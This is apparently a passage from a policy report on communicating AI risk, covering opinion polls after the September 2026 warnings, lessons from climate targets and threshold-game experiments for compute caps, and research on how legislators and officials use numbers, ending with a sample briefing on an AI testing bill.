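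### Public opinion after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 reached an enormous audience, so they are a natural test of whether extinction messages can shift opinion. Polls from before and after the warnings show little change. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October the figure was 64%, in an AP-NORC poll that Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported. The two polls offered slightly different answer options, but a large swing would probably have been visible.

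Other measures barely moved either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Each month, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Only 1% named computers or technology in August, and again in September, although the September survey is dated a week before Coxon's post and may have missed most of the reaction. (Gallup has no separate category for AI, so some worries about it may appear under jobs.)

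The Quinnipiac poll that autumn found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not to stop it. These findings describe opinion after the warnings but don't show that the warnings caused it.

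The surge may have had effects that such polls miss, such as on legislators or people who were already worried. Its effects may also take longer to appear. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. On that view, an incident that affects people directly would matter more than any number of resignations. Data centres, which are visible and local, have already become an election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters in November opposed building them in their own community.

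A gap between the parties may also be opening. In June, the AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans within six points of each other on its main safety questions. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the parties could have already disagreed about the pace of AI in June while agreeing on off switches and testing. The gap could also have grown as President Trump argued against a slowdown. Repeating the June questions would be a cheap way for campaigners who want support from both parties to find out which explanation is right.

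### How 2°C and 1.5°C became common targets

Nearly every government has accepted a numerical limit on global warming, but AI policy has no equivalent. Reaching that agreement took about forty years. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. European environment ministers adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the world's governments accepted it at the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010. Small island states, some of which rising seas could make uninhabitable, had meanwhile campaigned for 1.5°C under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments combined the two targets, promising to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

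*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti et al., 2016) pointed out that no scientific assessment had ever clearly justified 2°C as a safe level. The target was a political choice that drew on science, and that was part of why it was useful. Groups that wanted less warming for different reasons could all ask for the same target and translate it into their own terms. Scientists turned it into a carbon dioxide budget, governments into dates for reaching net zero, and companies into yearly emissions cuts.

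People can easily misread a target that is simple to repeat. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Journalists and campaigners turned this into "12 years to save the planet", as if the climate would be fine until 2030 and lost afterwards. Myles Allen, one of the report's authors, objected that the panel had not drawn a boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons".

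Climate damage rises with every fraction of a degree. The same report projected that tropical coral reefs would decline by 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. A reader who sees 1.5°C as a cliff edge will worry too little about 1.4°C and may think there is nothing left to save at 1.6°C. The second mistake became easier to make after 2024, the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. One hot year doesn't breach the Paris target, which concerns the long-term average, but "world passes 1.5°C" is a simpler headline than one that explains the difference.

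Treating a compute threshold as a direct measure of danger is a mistake, as it is with the 1.5°C warming target. A compute threshold also changes meaning over time, because 10^25 operations produce a more capable model every year, while a degree of warming stays the same. A risk threshold, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, would be a closer equivalent of 1.5°C because its meaning stays fixed. But nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way scientists measure the world's temperature. Campaigners therefore have to choose between a compute threshold, which governments can check, and a risk threshold, which keeps its meaning.

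### Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games

Agreeing on a target is much easier than meeting it, and the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied why. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they had groups of ten students play a game for real money. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, which cost €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive chips, which cost €1 each, to a common pool. Every chip in the pool returned €0.05 to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15, which represented a climate catastrophe. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and announced how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

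In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The group could reach it if each player gave all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. In another version, the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The table shows what a player gains or loses by adding one more expensive chip when the pool stands at 149.

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 |
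|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chip | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Direct return to the player | €0.05 | €0.05 |
| Value to the player of a lower chance of catastrophe | €15.00 | €0.15 |
| Player's net result | Gain of €14.05 | Loss of €0.80 |
| Net result for the whole group | Gain of €149.50 | Gain of €1.00 |

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, the 150th chip prevents the catastrophe, so a player who expects the others to contribute does better by contributing too. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. The group would still gain from the chip, and would do best to contribute all 200. But each player does better by leaving the cost to others, and when all ten do this, they contribute almost nothing.

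The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Most groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but when it was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and groups usually failed to reach even the lowest possible threshold. These groups had still proposed targets and made pledges, but they didn't keep the pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains how countries can agree on a climate goal and then act as though the danger didn't exist.

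Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. When the players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, most groups still cooperated.

In a second study, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Cooperation often survived when the range was narrow and broke down when it was wide, with a fairly sharp dividing line between. The line follows from the payoffs. If *L* is the loss, *w* the width of the range, *c* the cost of a chip and *b* its direct return, a player gains from contributing when *L*/*w* + *b* is greater than *c*, or when

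*w* < *L* / (*c* − *b*).

Here that is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. If research narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50, the players would learn a good deal, but their incentives would stay the same.

### A compute cap with an unknown danger point

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous AI, or whether compute is even the right measure. A compute cap such as MIRI's 10^24 operations is therefore closer to the second game than to the first. If every government knew that catastrophe began at 10^26 operations, each would have its own reason to stay below it. When the danger point is unknown, a government can tell itself that going slightly over the cap adds only slightly to the risk. If the danger point were equally likely to lie in any of the four powers of ten between 10^24 and 10^28, a training run 10% over MIRI's cap would add about one percentage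 point to the chance of catastrophe, and another 10% would add about the same.

Some differences between the game and AI make cooperation easier, and others make it harder. A larger loss makes it easier, because *L* is in the numerator. One percentage point of risk is worth 15 cents when the loss is €15, but the same risk of human extinction ought to stop any government that believed in it. Many governments don't believe in it, though. The students knew for certain that a threshold existed and that falling short of it would cost them at least €10, whereas someone who agrees with the sceptics about AI may think the loss is close to zero. This disagreement could damage an agreement even if researchers found the danger point.

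The students' contributions also added up, so the group could make up for one player's failure. Under a compute cap, a single developer who trained a dangerous model could cause the catastrophe no matter how carefully everyone else behaved. Free-riding on other countries' restraint would then be a smaller problem than the fear that one of them was secretly racing ahead, so monitoring matters more than it does for carbon dioxide.

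The games also suggest a remedy: changing the payoffs. If players had to pay a fine of more than €0.80 for each expensive chip they withheld, contributing would be the better choice even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Players would be responding to a rule they know rather than a danger they can't locate. A compute cap with inspections and penalties could work the same way. A cap that relied on governments' fear of an unknown danger point would probably fail, as the students' pledges did.

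### Informing and persuading

Cooperation is easier when people know where the danger begins, so a campaigner has a reason to claim that it begins abruptly at a compute cap, for example by saying "Above 10^24 operations, AI becomes deadly." More people might support the cap if they believed this, but nobody knows it to be true. Opponents could also easily attack the claim, because companies have already released models trained with far more compute and no catastrophe has followed.

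In *Five rules for evidence communication*, Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) ask experts to inform people, not persuade them. They advise communicators to present benefits and harms in fair proportion, disclose what they don't know, state how good the evidence is and warn people about likely misinformation. Their reasoning is partly practical, since people who notice they are being steered may stop trusting the source, even when it has something urgent to tell them.

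Some of the same researchers gave British readers either a persuasive or a balanced text about nuclear power (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022). Readers considered the balanced text more trustworthy, especially if they had started out neutral or opposed. But those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly. In a parallel experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, the choice of text made no difference to whether people intended to get vaccinated. So persuasion can win support, at least for a while, and a campaigner who gives it up may lose some of that support.

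Trippenbach and colleagues reply, in effect, that informing people isn't enough when they rarely think about an issue, because most won't read a balanced account of it. Meanwhile, the technology industry is lobbying against regulation, and when the public isn't paying attention, lobbyists and officials decide the outcome. The authors would therefore start with harms that people already care about and use public pressure to obtain independent audits, testing before release and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the plan could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

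Much of this is compatible with informing people. Every message has to put something first, and a parent who hears about chatbots and children is hearing about a real problem. The harder case is Seismic's use of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Seismic writes that a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, and it recommends vivid stories like this regardless of how common the harm is. A campaign that relies on this effect works only if people overestimate the number of cases. Adding the number of known cases, or saying that nobody has counted them, would correct the mistake, though it might make the story less powerful.

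Framing also raises a question of consent. Someone who signs a petition about children's safety may not want to support a cap on training the largest models, and could feel tricked on learning that this was the aim. One test is whether the person would still sign after reading a sentence about the wider purpose. The focus groups backed six policies whether or not they feared catastrophe, which suggests that many people would. If so, campaigners have little to gain by leaving the sentence out. A message that passes the test might read, "Companies should let independent experts test their most powerful AI before release. The tests would check whether it encourages teenagers to harm themselves, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it could escape human control. Experts disagree about how likely the worst of these is."

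## How policymakers use numbers

Legislators and officials handle numbers somewhat better than the average adult, but they make many of the same mistakes. They also have more to do with the numbers. If a bill covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a voter can just approve or disapprove, while a legislator may have to amend the figure, answer a company that calls it too low, and explain it to colleagues who haven't read the bill.

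### A probability test for members of parliament

In late 2011, interviewers asked 97 British members of parliament (MPs) for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The answer is 25%, and 40% of the MPs got it right. When the Royal Statistical Society repeated the test with 101 MPs in the winter of 2021–22, 52% were right, according to Masters in *Behind the numbers*. The Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that the share who answered 50% fell from 45% to 32%.

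MPs probably improved, but the samples are so small that the change could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24. The second survey was also online, so an MP could have looked up the answer or asked an aide.

In December 2021 the society put the same questions to 2,001 British adults. Masters gives their results in a companion article.

| Question | MPs who were right | Public who were right |
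|---|---|---|
| Chance of two heads in two tosses | 52% | 25% |
| Mean of five rolls of a die | 64% | About 25% |
| Chance of having a virus after a positive test | 16% | 15% |

MPs did no better than the public on the question most like those they face in AI policy. It described a virus test that wrongly gives a positive result to 1 in 1,000 people without the virus, and asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have it. The right answer was "Not enough information to know", because the chance depends on how common the virus is and how many infections the test misses. If an AI company told a committee that its misuse filter has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, without saying how common misuse is or how much of it the filter misses, most of these MPs would probably not notice the omission.

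The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?* reports that about 75% of MPs in the first round said they felt confident with numbers. Since 60% got the coin question wrong, at least 35% were both confident and wrong. Such people are unlikely to ask for an explanation, so a briefing should include one.

### How security officials act on probabilities

National security officials regularly make decisions on uncertain evidence, often with the odds described only in words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* that American military planners privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

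Many agencies still avoid numbers because they fear that a figure such as 65% will look more scientific than it is and encourage leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials, mostly military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public. In the first experiment, people read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages, with the probabilities given to some in words and to others in numbers. Everyone then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

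Numbers made people more cautious. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the hostage raid fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Members of the public also became less willing to act. In the other group of officials, who considered three different operations, the overall difference in support was close to zero, so the effect on officials may depend on the case.

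Friedman and colleagues don't know why numbers had this effect, but arithmetic may be part of the reason. In one version of the hostage scenario, the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, and soldiers were "very likely" to be able to rescue them if they were there. The numerical version gave these chances as 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of a successful rescue. That sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely".

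This caution wouldn't always favour AI safety. In the experiment, waiting meant not sending soldiers, but when an official is deciding whether to block an AI model already on sale, waiting leaves the model available.

People who read numbers felt slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Numbers had a clearer effect on people who had to estimate probabilities themselves. In the second experiment, officials and members of the public judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and the officials among them made errors 14% larger, as measured by the Brier score.

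The Brier score is the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Someone who gives a statement a 95% chance scores 0.0025 if it is true and 0.9025 if it is false. At 80%, the scores are 0.04 and 0.64. Moving from 80% to 95% improves the score by 0.0375 if the statement is true and worsens it by 0.2625 if it is false, so it improves the average score only for someone who is right more than 87.5% of the time.

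Most of the damage from using percentages came from the weakest estimators, and percentages did no significant harm among people with above-median accuracy. Training may also help. Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A committee can reasonably ask expert witnesses on AI for numerical probabilities, but should expect some of the numbers to be too close to 0 or 100%.

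### Stories and expert information

Legislators have to read a number before it can influence them. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers measured whether legislators clicked a link to read more, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it.

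*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among legislators emailed expert information and 34% higher among those emailed stories. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, which is a problem for anyone trying to reach the legislators with the least access to expertise.

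The increases are relative, so they may be small in absolute terms. A click doesn't show that anyone understood the information or changed their mind, and an aide may have clicked instead of the policymaker.

Other research suggests caution about using stories. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes trials in which stories worked better when senders told their own rather than someone else's. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can even weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies.

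It is unclear how much outsiders can change legislators' positions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a field experiment with briefings on real bills, which gives a fairly optimistic picture of how lawmakers use information. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, found that lobbying had no effect in four field experiments in two state legislatures. The Niskanen Center also reports evidence that lawmakers follow colleagues who know the subject. When a legislator joined a committee, their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's issues. A briefing may therefore be most useful if it gives one committee member a figure they can explain to colleagues.

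### What officials understand and want to know

Policies are harder to summarise than medical treatments. *Winners and losers*, a 2018 review by Brick and colleagues, explains that policies affect different groups in different ways, have several outcomes at once, take a long time to work and have very uncertain effects. The usual solution is a table of icons and scores.

*Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers* (Brick and Freeman, 2021) tested the icons used by Britain's What Works Centres, which summarise evidence about public services. Brick and Freeman showed the icons without labels to 252 members of the public and 452 users of the centres, and asked what each one meant. The users did only a little better than the public. No more than 14% of the users recognised any of the three icons for quality of evidence, and the most common guess for a padlock was "data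 security".

People understood a percentage even less well. One centre rated a policy "Effectiveness: 67%", a score in which experts had combined effectiveness, certainty and harms. When asked to pick the score's meaning from a list, only 6% of users and 5% of the public chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The most common answer was that the policy works 67 times out of 100. An AI "risk score" of 67% would be easy to misread in the same way.

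Both groups most wanted to know how well a policy works and how good the evidence is. Policymakers' next priorities were the financial cost and the possible harms. Participants strongly preferred separate outcomes to one combined score. These results are only a rough guide to what legislators want, because about one in eight of the regular users called themselves policymakers and about half of the users dropped out before the end.

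### Testimony from people who brief lawmakers on AI

Campaigners who brief lawmakers on AI risk have also described their own work. These are personal accounts by people who choose what to report and who mostly meet lawmakers willing to see them.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, reports briefing more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and bringing together over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. It also reports briefing over 100 members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025. These totals suggest that many lawmakers will listen to a blunt warning about extinction, but they don't show what the lawmakers understood or how many would have agreed without a briefing.

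*Cheat Sheet*, an April 2026 card for volunteers who meet lawmakers, recommends testing new arguments on staff because they are candid about what works. It also lists statistics to mention, including a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive. The card does not give a time period for this figure, so a lawmaker who repeated it in a debate would have no answer if an opponent asked what period it covered.

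In a written statement to the US Senate, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, called human extinction the "most likely outcome" of developing smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He stated the condition clearly but didn't give a probability. "Most likely" means a chance above 50% if there are only two possible outcomes, but it could mean as little as 21% if there are five.

Lawmakers often have other AI problems in mind. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members raised chatbots that handle sensitive government data, fake pornography and military AI that might refuse to allow lethal force, according to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). After AI companies briefed a House committee that month, Representative Andrew Garbarino said such meetings help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with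 House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A briefing can help by listing the questions nobody has answered yet.

### Numbers that have to work in law

An expert can honestly tell the public that a risk is "about 10%", but a statute needs a precise threshold so that developers and judges can tell whether a duty applies. This table compares what a policymaker has to do with each kind of number.

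| Task | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it into law | State the number and which stages of training count | State the test and the score that triggers a duty | State who makes the estimate and by what method |
| Check it | Inspect the developer's computing records | Have an outside evaluator repeat the test | Review the method, since nobody can observe the probability |
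| Defend it to opponents | Show which companies it covers | Show what the model did in the test | Explain why other experts give different figures |
| Revise it | When developers learn to do more with less compute | When the test becomes too easy or out of date | When new evidence changes the estimate |

Probability is the hardest number to use in law, although it is the closest to what voters care about. It can still help a legislator decide whether a bill is worth passing.

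Legislators may also defend a threshold for different reasons than scientists would. When California state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he stressed in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that it would cover only a few well-resourced companies, and only their leading models. The limit on companies answers opponents who worry about start-ups. His claim about leading models holds only as long as the most capable models also require the most compute.

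### A half-page briefing

The following briefing is for a state legislator who has to vote on a bill. The bill and the test are invented, but the compute cost and the survey result are real estimates.

The bill would require an independent test of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting all stages of training, before the developer releases it. Computing on that scale costs roughly $100 million, so few small companies will be affected at first. The threshold determines which models must be tested, but it does not show that larger models are dangerous or that smaller ones are safe. The state would review it every January. In the test, the model would try to break into 20 well-defended practice networks without human help. If it broke into 5 or more, the developer could not release it until the evaluator confirmed that its safeguards work. Nobody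 can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. When a 2026 survey asked AI experts how likely it is that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median answer was 2%. Nothing in the bill depends on this estimate. We do not know what the test would cost or how long it would delay a release, so the committee should ask evaluators about both.

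The compute threshold appears as a power of ten because the law would use that form, and also in words because they still make sense if the exponent loses its superscript formatting. The legislator can use the dollar figure to answer opponents who worry about small companies. That figure is not part of the legal test because computing gets cheaper, and "at first" is included to warn that the bill will cover more companies as prices fall.

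The capability threshold is a count, "5 or more of 20", because evaluators can check a count but could disagree about whether a model is "highly capable". The result still depends partly on luck. A model with a 25% chance of breaking into each network will break into fewer than five about 41% of the time. If the developer could run the test three times and report the lowest count, the model would get below the threshold about 80% of the time. The bill itself should therefore state that the first result stands, or require more networks.

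The legislator gives the chance of catastrophe as a percentage because "1 in 50" would make the same chance seem larger. The legislator writes "a tenth of humanity" in words so that a hurried reader doesn't confuse 10% of people with a 10% chance. "Half said 2% or more and half said 2% or less" is longer than "experts say 2%", but it prevents an opponent from embarrassing the legislator with an expert who says 20%. Stating that nothing in the bill depends on the estimate lets colleagues who think 2% is far too high vote for the bill anyway.

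In the last paragraph, the writer admits not knowing the cost or delay because policymakers will ask about them, and an invented figure would be easy to attack. Nobody has tested this briefing on legislators. As a simple first check, a few legislative staff could read it and explain the bill in their own words. The writer could listen for the mistaken beliefs that models below 10^26 are safe and that experts expect AI to kill 2% of people.
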